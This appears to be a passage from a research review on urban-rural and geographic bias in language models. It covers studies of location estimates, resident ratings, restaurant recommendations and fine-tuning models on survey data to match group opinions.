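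The table shows two of the models' average errors, as a percentage of the true figure, in the ten largest and ten smallest areas.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, largest | GPT-3.5 Turbo, smallest | GPT-4, largest | GPT-4, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 15.0 | 23.3 | 13.2 | 23.4 |
| Number of employees | 100.1 | 323.0 | 68.6 | 244.2 |
| Driving times | 83.4 | 188.5 | 56.5 | 232.8 |

The salary result is the most convincing. For a job that pays $70,000, GPT-4 would typically be off by about $9,000 in the largest areas and $16,000 in the smallest. The gap for employee numbers is wider, but measuring errors as percentages exaggerates it. An overestimate of 500 people is a 250% error for an employer with 200 workers but only 2.5% for one with 20,000.

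Population explained at most 17% of the variation in errors between areas, with the highest figure for GPT-4's salary estimates. The comparison leaves out rural places, since even the smallest area, around Eagle Pass in Texas, counts as metropolitan. Campanella and van der Goot measured only the size of the errors, so their results don't show whether the models made small cities look richer or poorer than they are.

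### Rating the people who live in a place

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, tested whether models rate people more favourably in some places than in others. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. The models rated both facts, such as population density, and residents' average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic.

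The models' factual ratings were fairly accurate, with rank correlations to the true values reaching 0.84 for population density and 0.89 for temperature. For the personal traits, the researchers thought an unbiased model should rate every place the same, rate places at random or refuse to answer. Instead, the ratings tended to rise with infant survival, the researchers' measure of living conditions. This correlation was highest, at 0.70, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of intelligence.

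A correlation shows how consistently a model favours better-off places, but not by how much. Manvi and colleagues therefore combined it with two other quantities:

bias score = correlation × average deviation × (share of prompts answered)²

The average deviation is how far a model's ratings are, on average, from their own mean. The table shows the results for intelligence when each model gave its most probable rating.

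| Model | Correlation with infant survival | Average deviation | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Mixtral's score is lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's because it answered only 67% of the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly every place the same rating. When the researchers averaged its possible ratings, weighted by probability, its correlation rose to 0.59, but the average deviation was still only 0.07, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

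These ratings are better evidence of a bias towards wealth than towards cities. Infant survival was a better predictor of them than population density, the share of built-up land or the brightness of lights at night. In the San Francisco Bay Area, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated people in Oakland as less intelligent than people in the smaller, richer cities around Palo Alto.

Infant survival differs greatly between rich and poor countries, so a worldwide correlation reveals little about how a model would rate a city and a village in the same country. Manvi and colleagues suggest that population density could replace infant survival in the bias score to measure bias towards urban places. Researchers would still need to compare places within each country and account for income.

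The prompt also told models to reply only with a number, which people rarely ask for in conversation, so the researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to recommend countries to live in or visit. One request was for somewhere far from "the buzz of any cities" with intellectual neighbours. Across five requests, the countries it named had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, against 14 for those it didn't. So the preference for richer places also appeared in its advice, including when the user wanted to avoid cities.

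### What models consider a normal city

Users often mention "a city" without saying which, so the model has to assume something about its size and surroundings. In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models anonymous data on real urban areas, covering 40 characteristics such as population, infrastructure and tree height. For each characteristic, the models rated how typical each area was of what people mean by a city, on a scale from 1 to 7.

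The models generally gave higher ratings to larger, more built-up and faster-growing places with more infrastructure. In the fifth of areas they rated most typical for population, the median population was about 500,000, compared with 110,000 for urban areas in general. If a model simply rated larger cities as more typical, its top fifth would be the largest 20% of cities, and their median would be the 90th percentile, which is where 500,000 falls. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models treat half a million as the typical size of a city.

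Philadelphia and San Antonio ranked as the most typical cities, while Tataouine in Tunisia and Bannu in Pakistan ranked near the bottom. Development seems to explain much of this pattern too. On characteristics other than size, European cities ranked 14.1 percentage points above the global baseline and North American cities 10.3 points above. After the researchers adjusted for population, built-up area, density and human development, European cities were only 4.2 points above the baseline and North American cities were 2.3 points below it.

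A typical city isn't necessarily a good one, so the researchers also asked the models how desirable the areas were. Only 16 of the 60 combinations of model and characteristic gave results reliable enough to compare, and in those, typicality and desirability had rank correlations of at least 0.90. Most of the 16 were about population trends or the amount of non-residential building. The models might prefer growing, busy places, or they might barely distinguish between the two questions.

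The areas were all urban, so the ratings can't show whether models prefer cities to villages. Most people would probably call Philadelphia a more typical city than a town of 50,000, even if they would rather live in the town.

Groups of people also differ in how they judge cities' safety, beauty and wealth. *Large language models perceive cities through a culturally uneven baseline* (Zhao et al., 2026) found that models only partly reproduced these differences.

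### Which restaurants do models recommend?

A model's recommendations show what it favours without the need to ask it for a rating. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated each request for 320 imaginary users who differed in age, income and other traits.

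On average, 31.1% of the restaurants a model named didn't match any real one nearby. The newer models did better, at about 24%. In a regression, invented restaurants were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews, fewer graduates and lower population density. With those traits held equal, they were also more common in richer neighbourhoods.

To separate preference from lack of knowledge, the researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants to choose from. The models almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants, but on average each model left out 41.5% of the list across all 320 users. If the models had chosen at random, they would have recommended practically every restaurant at least once. All five models left out the same 18.8% of restaurants, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions were unrelated.

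The models were much more likely to recommend restaurants with more reviews, while average rating made little difference. This could hurt small-town restaurants if they competed with city ones, but a user who asks about a small town wants restaurants in that town. Among the big-city neighbourhoods in the study, the models omitted slightly more of the listed restaurants in denser areas and in those with more graduates, so a preference for such neighbourhoods can't explain the omissions.

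The models also favoured independent restaurants with table service over fast-food chains. In a simulation where a tenth of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations, the average McDonald's lost about $42,000 a year and the average independent restaurant gained about $14,000. The models were compared with where people in these five cities actually eat, so this preference isn't evidence of an urban taste. Their choices may be closer to those of people who write restaurant reviews.

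### Does a low opinion of a place mean different values?

A model that rates people in a poor county as less intelligent is biased against them, but it could still answer questions about divorce the way they do.

The desirability ratings are closer to a measure of values, because they concern what makes a place good. To calculate a value skew, researchers would need urban and rural people to rate the same descriptions. If rural people preferred smaller, slower-growing places and urban people didn't, the models' ratings would be closer to urban people's.

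The prejudice against poor places in the ratings of residents resembles the European survey results, in which models' default answers were closer to those of better-off people but had no urban lean. Both patterns could arise because better-off people wrote a disproportionate share of the training text. But the two studies have no models in common, so it isn't clear whether the models most prejudiced against poor places are also the furthest from poor people's opinions.

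None of these studies measures both a model's knowledge of places and its agreement with the people who live there. Manvi and colleagues tested knowledge and judgement for the same places but didn't compare the models' opinions with the residents'. Researchers could add such a comparison to the LocalBench questions, but few surveys have enough respondents in a single county, so they would probably have to group the counties by settlement type and use survey answers from each group. If a model answered questions about rural counties least accurately but matched rural people's survey answers as well as urban people's, its weaker knowledge of rural places wouldn't have given it urban values.

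## Do targeted data and fine-tuning close the gaps?

Fine-tuning small open models on survey answers improves their predictions of what a named group will say, but it often makes the models' answers less varied. Attempts to move a model's default answers towards a particular population have had mixed results. Most of this research is about countries, ethnic groups and religions, so it applies to rural people only by analogy.

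Closing an urban-rural gap can mean making the model answer more accurately when a prompt describes a rural person, or moving its default answers closer to rural people's. Success at one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a model can learn which answers go with the words "lives in a rural area" and still answer as before when a prompt doesn't contain them.

A developer who moves the default answers also has to choose between removing the urban skew and representing the whole population. If a fifth of Americans are rural, then based on Pew's 2018 figures, a model that matched the whole country on whether newcomers strengthen society would agree 59% of the time and have an urban skew of 14 points. A model that agreed 52% of the time, halfway between urban and rural people, would have no skew but would be 7 points from the country as a whole.

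### How supervised fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a trained model and train it further on examples of the answers they want. With survey data, each example has a prompt that describes a person or group and asks a survey question, and a target, which is the answer that person or group gave. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. A program then calculates the loss, which is higher when the model gives the target a lower probability, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce it, repeating this thousands of times. To save computing power, many researchers use LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

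When the target is a single answer and the model gives it probability *q*, the usual loss is

loss = −ln *q*

The target can also be a group's full distribution of answers. If *p* is the share of people who chose an option and *q* is the model's probability for it, the loss adds up over the options:

loss = −Σ *p* ln *q*

The choice of target matters a lot. Suppose 40% of rural people agree that newcomers strengthen society and 60% disagree. The table shows the loss for three models under each target.

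| Model's probability that a rural person agrees | Loss if the target is the most common answer | Loss if the target is the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

If most rural people disagree with a statement, training on the most common answer pushes the model towards predicting that none of them agree. When the target is the full distribution of answers, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual share who agree. Training on many individuals' answers has the same effect, because the average of their separate losses equals the loss on the full distribution.

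A model that learned to always give each group's most common answer would turn the 24-point gap on immigration into a 100-point gap, with every city person agreeing and every rural person disagreeing. It would do the same to the 15-point gap on abortion. It would erase the 7-point gap on whether women still face significant obstacles, since majorities of both groups say they do.

Some researchers therefore train models to predict how opinions are distributed within a group. SubPOP, a 2025 project by Suh and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning models on survey data. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* cites it among projects that improved models' cultural alignment by training them on opinion surveys.

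Researchers check what a model has learned by testing it on data they left out of training. Leaving out some people shows whether the model has learned how their group answers those questions. Leaving out whole groups shows whether it can combine what it learned about, for example, farmers and graduates to predict how farmers with degrees will answer. Leaving out questions is the most relevant test for a chatbot, because users will ask about things that no survey covers.

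### Ninety-eight groups in Singapore

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested left-out groups in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, using 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to 214 World Values Survey questions. They sorted people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and by pairs of these traits, which gave 98 groups with enough respondents. The target was each group's most common answer.

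They trained seven open models on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48. For example, the training data included Malays and people aged 55 to 64 as separate groups, while the test included Malays aged 55 to 64. The table shows how often, in percent, a model gave a test group's most common answer.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven | 45.0 | 62.4 |
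| Sailor2-8B (largest gain) | 35.6 | 72.0 |
| Phi-4-mini (smallest gain) | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.4 | not trained |

The average gain was 17.4 percentage points, enough for small models to overtake GPT-4.1. But the test overlapped with the training data. It used the same 214 questions, and every Malay aged 55 to 64, for example, had already contributed to the training answers for Malays and for that age group.

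On 49 of the questions, all groups had the same most common answer, so a model could get those right by memorising one national answer to each. The fairest baseline would be a rule that ignores the group and always gives Singapore's most common answer. If that rule scored 60%, the models would have learned mostly about Singapore as a whole and very little about how its groups differ. The main results compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so they don't show how much the models learned about those differences.

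Most of the improvement was also limited to multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues had another model compare the small models' free-form replies with GPT-4.1's. Training raised the small models' win rate on values by only 2.2 percentage points on average, and several models' changes weren't statistically significant.

Singapore is a city-state, so the study can't show whether the method would work for rural people, but it does show that a developer could prepare the data cheaply. A national survey that records settlement type contains everything needed to make the same kind of training pairs for rural graduates or young farmers.

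### Did the gaps between groups widen?

Accuracy counts all wrong predictions equally, so Tan and colleagues also measured how far each prediction was from the group's most common answer, as a share of the scale. Training reduced this error from about 0.27 to 0.17 on average.

Tan and colleagues compared groups by taking the difference between the best and worst group and dividing it by the larger of the two figures. This measure fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy, so the groups became more equal. It rose by 0.056 for the size of the errors, and they conclude that training widened the disparity.

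That conclusion depends on measuring the gap as a proportion. The table shows the average error for two of the groups.

| Group | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 55 to 64 | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Chinese aged 25 to 34 | 0.239 | 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.074 | 0.070 |

The error for older Malays was 31% higher than the error for young Chinese people before training and 48% higher afterwards. But the absolute difference between the two errors shrank slightly, as did the difference between the errors for Malay Muslims and Chinese Protestants, which fell from 0.041 to 0.034.

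Predictions for older Malays improved a lot, but proportionally less than those for young Chinese people. A pollster who needs errors below a fixed limit would care about the size of the error, while someone worried about equal treatment might care about the ratio between the two groups' errors. The value skew is a difference, so a study of rural people that reported only the skew could miss a widening ratio.

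Giving every group the same number of training examples didn't make the models equally good at imitating them all. Before training, the models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and Tan and colleagues suspect that groups whose values already fit a model's are easier for it to learn. They suggest using more examples from the worst-served groups or adding a penalty for unequal errors to the loss. If rural people turned out to be harder to learn, a developer could try the same remedies.

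### Closer to people on average, but less varied

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found that training a model on individual answers can narrow the range of opinion it expresses, although in principle it should teach the model the whole range. They trained six open models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries and tested them on 80 other people per country. Each prompt described one person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

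After training, all six models moved closer to people's real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but their answers became less diverse. The diversity score compares answers from people in different countries. On questions with ordered options, it is the distance between two answers as a percentage of the scale. Real people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 after it. On a typical question, people collectively used 3.6 of the available options, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

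Some of this loss is normal, because when people's traits change the odds of each answer only slightly, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give nearly everyone the same one. The untrained models' answers may also have varied more partly because those models exaggerated how much people's traits matter.

But the trained models didn't always make the best guess. When the survey asked how much people trust those of another nationality, 53.8% said they trusted them somewhat and 26.9% said not very much. Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Answering "somewhat" would have matched more people and been closer to their answers on average, at 0.62 steps away on the scale instead of 0.77.

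Alignment improved on average but fell in some cases. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's score dropped from 51.5 to 37.6. Training a model on rural answers could likewise improve its alignment with rural people overall while worsening it for rural Muslims or rural liberals.

The collapse might be less severe with more data, since 280 people is a small training set for 14 countries. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so other training methods could give different results. They trained a version without the American and Australian answers, and it lost its variety too, so those answers didn't cause the collapse.

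### Do the answers still fit together?

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested a model trained on ordinary writing instead of survey answers. The model, OpinionGPT, is small and has a separate adapter for each of several groups. Its developers trained the adapters on Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as r/AskAGerman. The researchers compared OpinionGPT with persona prompting of Phi-3, the model it was built on, for ten groups that included Germans, women, older people and conservatives.

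OpinionGPT's answers to individual questions were closer to people's for eight of the ten groups. Its answers often varied more than people's did, so fine-tuning doesn't always make answers more uniform. OpinionGPT's answers may have varied more because forum posts by many writers contain more disagreement than a few hundred survey answers.

OpinionGPT did worse than persona prompting at reproducing the links between questions. The researchers took each group's average answer to each question and checked whether groups that scored high on one question also scored high on another. They then compared this pattern across all pairs of questions with the pattern in the human data. The correlation was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for persona prompting, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human respondents. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the correlation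 was −0.02 for OpinionGPT and 0.24 for persona prompting.

Such a model could miss, for example, that the more religious groups are also more opposed to divorce. OpinionGPT may be especially prone to this because it trains a separate adapter for each group, while persona prompting uses the same model for all groups.

None of the ten groups was rural. A developer could add a rural adapter trained on forums for farmers or small towns, but rural Americans are less likely than urban ones to use Reddit, and those who do may not be typical of rural Americans.

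### Learning from one person's answers

Adapting a model to each person also avoids treating rural people as interchangeable. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a person's answer to a survey question from their other answers in the same survey.

A separate full-size adapter for every user would take a lot of storage, and a few dozen answers aren't enough to train one well. Li and colleagues therefore start with an adapter trained on everybody's answers. They break the change it makes to the model into a set of directions that all users share, then learn how strongly each user should move along them:

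*W*ᵤ = *W*₀ + *U*(*Σ* + *C*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ + *α*ᵤ*β*ᵤᵀ

*W*₀ is a table of numbers in the original model, and *W*ᵤ is the version for one user. *U* and *V* hold the shared directions, and *Σ* holds their usual strengths. Only the small table *C*ᵤ and the last term are specific to the user. The last term covers whatever the shared directions miss. This takes about 2% of the storage of a separate adapter.

The data came from four Pew surveys and the General Social Survey. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of three methods predicted correctly. The first two use Llama 2, an old, small model. For the third, the researchers gave GPT-5 each person's profile and five most relevant earlier answers, without extra training.

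| Survey | Llama 2 with one shared adapter | Llama 2 adapted to each person | GPT-5 with earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 63.9 | 68.3 | 63.8 |
| Trust in science | 70.5 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| Family and relationships | 57.7 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Economic inequality | 46.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| General Social Survey | 37.9 | 39.7 | 51.1 |

Adapting the model to individuals helped on every survey, but on the General Social Survey the adapted model still did far worse than a stronger model that was shown some of the person's earlier answers. A company with access to a good model might therefore gain more from asking users a few questions than from training.

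Personal adapters also need many answers from each person. When the researchers kept only a tenth of each person's training data, personal adapters became less accurate than a shared adapter on the gender survey (63.3% compared with 65.2%) and on trust in science. The researchers also chose the 200 people who had answered the most questions in each survey. Most chatbot users will never supply that much information, and people who rarely answer surveys may be harder to predict.

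This approach could serve a rural Democrat better than any model of rural opinion would. It doesn't help someone who opens a chatbot for the first time and asks about their marriage, because the model can still give only its default answer.

### Models built in India

If models are skewed because they learned from the wrong people's text, building them locally from local text might fix the problem. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing six models trained for Indian languages and users with six global models.

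One test used 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans clearly differ. The researchers measured how similar each model's answers were to each country's, and subtracted the American figure from the Indian one. They then divided the result by the largest value it could have, given how far apart the two countries were:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

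A score of 1 means fully Indian, −1 means fully American, and 0 means neither. The score expresses value skew as a share of the gap between the two human groups. This would suit urban-rural comparisons because a small skew would no longer look trivial on a question where the groups hardly differ.

It would be harder to use for urban and rural Americans, though, because dividing by a very small gap makes the result unstable. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept only questions on which the two countries differed by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same measure, urban and rural Americans differ by only about 0.2 on whether newcomers strengthen society, one of the questions that divides them most.

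None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, one of the strongest, had a lean of −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from. It gave 98% of its probability to "very bad" when asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In the surveys, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose that answer.

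The same question shows a weakness in the comparison. The survey recorded a refusal for 19% of Indians but fewer than 1% of Americans, and Sarvam-M almost never picked that option. A model that always gives an opinion will look less like Indian respondents on a question like this, whatever its opinion is.

Other tests without this problem gave similar results. Agarwal and colleagues used ten World Values Survey questions to place the models on a map of world values. With ordinary prompts, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was. Local training also often hurt knowledge of Indian customs. On questions about Indian etiquette that named only the country, Mistral 3.1 was right 61% of the time and Sarvam-M 35%.

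Changing the prompt barely helped. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average person in India moved their lean by an average of 0.02, and asking in Hindi moved it by 0.06.

They also had 115 Indians write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to those Indians wrote without AI than essays written with GPT-4o were. When one participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. When the researchers told it the user was Indian, its first suggestions were always Indian foods, festivals and people, but its descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

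Agarwal and colleagues think the training data is the cause. The developers of three of the Indian models had machine-translated English examples into Indian languages. Training on translated examples teaches a model to express the same content in Hindi, so there's little reason to expect the opinions it expresses to change.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by training one model on translated text and another on original Indian text. The Indian models were also small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and a larger one trained mostly on Indian writing could do better. Its developers would still need to compare it with people in different parts of India, because a model that matched the national averages used in the study might fit people in Mumbai much better than villagers in Bihar.

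### Values from Sri Lankan newspapers

A project in Sri Lanka had more success, though some of the improvement had little to do with values. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed Sri Lankans online about their values in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. They used GPT-5 Mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short examples, each explaining how a situation supports one of these values, then machine-translated the examples into Sinhala.

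Models had to pick which of two statements about a situation was justifiable. Answers that weren't in the required format counted as unusable. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for all questions and then for usable answers only. The second figure assumes that unusable answers were scored as wrong in the first.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Usable only, before | Usable only, after |
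|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, fully retrained | 61.0 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, adapter | 64.5 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, adapter | 73.4 | 56.9 | 73.5 | 57.0 |

Giving fewer unusable answers accounted for about half of the smaller Qwen model's gain and all of the larger one's. Training may still have helped the larger model if the questions it had previously failed to answer were the hardest ones. Some of the improvement could also come from the 50,000 general Sinhala examples mixed into the training data.

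Aya-Expanse got much worse at the test, although it did well at writing explanations like those in its training data. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different training settings. Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters did best overall, scoring 95.3% without any Sri Lankan training. A developer might do better to start with a stronger model than to train a weak one on local values.

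The survey shows how difficult it is to decide what local values are. Its 205 respondents were online volunteers, so they may not represent people with poor internet access. The 50% cut-off also made small differences decisive: equality was included with 52.5% and community was excluded with 46.9%, although each figure had a margin of error of about 5 points even at an unusually low 85% confidence level. Democracy, peace and cooperation also fell below the cut-off.

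Question wording probably explains some of these results. In a pilot, many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when the survey named it, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation instead. A developer who surveyed rural people about their values would face the same problem, and a model trained on the answers would learn any errors as facts about rural life.

News is also an imperfect source of local views. The stories came from two national outlets that publish in English, the Daily Mirror and News First, whose journalists may have more in common with educated people in Colombo than with farmers. Stories from small-town papers would suit a rural model better, though professional writers produce those too.

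### An experiment with rural answers

These projects trained models on data from countries, ethnic groups, forum members and individuals, and their main results compare those groups and individuals. To find out whether training can close an urban-rural gap, researchers would have to measure the gap, train the model on rural data and measure the gap again.

Researchers could start with three copies of one model, leave one unchanged, train another on rural people's survey answers, and train the third on an equal number of urban people's answers to the same questions. The two groups of respondents would need a similar mix of education, age and region. Otherwise, the rural copy might just learn the views of people without degrees. The General Social Survey's ten-category place variable would make this comparison possible for Americans.

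The copy trained on urban answers is needed because any survey training could bring a model closer to everyone's answers, if only by teaching it the right answer format. The table shows what the results might look like, measured as Wasserstein-1 distances on questions left out of training.

| Training data | Distance from urban people | Distance from rural people | Value skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
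| Urban answers | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Rural answers | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In this example, training on rural answers reduces the skew by 0.05, but training on urban answers also reduces it by 0.01, so only about 0.04 comes from the answers being rural. The model trained on urban answers also ends up closer to rural people than the original model was. Without that model for comparison, researchers would overestimate the effect of the rural data.

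The researchers should test every copy both with and without a description of the respondent, since answers given in a persona might improve while the default answers stay the same. They should also check how much the answers vary within each group, because the average distance could be small even if the minority views of rural people had disappeared.

Researchers could test the effect of rural writing by training further copies of the model on text instead of survey answers, such as articles from small-town and big-city newspapers on the same subjects. Ideally, they would add the text during pretraining, because a little fine-tuning may not outweigh what the model learned before. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this happened with the Indian models.

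Developers can check their own models without waiting for such an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing each new model before release on a national survey and with a small group of local people, who can notice problems that a questionnaire misses. Some governments already do something similar, called rural proofing, in which officials consider how a policy would affect rural areas before they adopt it. Developers could publish a model's urban and rural distances alongside its other test results and ask rural users to try it on everyday questions.

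### Should a model match a group's opinions?

Even if training works, it may be unwise. Tan and colleagues warn that teaching a model each group's most common answer could reinforce the belief that a person's group determines what they think. For example, a rural woman who supports abortion rights would be talking to a model that had learned that people like her don't support them. The stereotype could spread if the model's answers shaped what city people believe about the countryside.

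Training on full distributions answers part of this objection. A model that had learned them well would estimate that 46% of rural Americans think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, which is much less stereotyped than "rural people oppose abortion". Models without this training often exaggerate the differences between groups, so accurate training could make their output less prejudiced.

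This is a good reply when someone wants to know what rural people think. It's much weaker when a rural person asks for advice, because the model can know that 46% of a group holds a view without knowing whether this user does. A distribution makes the model's guess less confident, but it would still be guessing the user's moral views from where they live.

Agarwal and colleagues describe three alternatives from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues. A model could include the range of reasonable views in every answer, adopt whatever views the user asks for, or give each answer as often as it occurs in the population. Answering in proportion suits simulated surveys but would be strange in a conversation, since a user who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice about their marriage. Adopting the user's views respects their choice, but the user has to state them first, and the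 model may then only tell them what they already believe.

Giving a range of views seems best for most personal questions, because rural and urban users can both find their own position in the answer. But the developer still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include and which to mention first, and those decisions could favour city people too. A multiple-choice survey can't detect this, since it forces the model to pick one option.

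A model also arguably shouldn't match some opinions, however common they are. Before fine-tuning, some of the models in the Singapore study refused to answer questions about homosexuality or domestic violence, and fine-tuning mostly stopped the refusals. That's useful in a survey simulation, which is meant to report what people think. In a chatbot, the same training could lead a model to tell someone that violence in their marriage is acceptable because most people in their group had said so.

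A model that imitates rural people accurately could also help others impersonate them. Tan and colleagues mention targeted propaganda and fake grassroots support as possible misuses. A company that wanted to build a quarry near a village could use such a model to write hundreds of convincing letters of support from imaginary villagers. A local council would find these harder to recognise as fake than letters based on crude caricatures of rural people.
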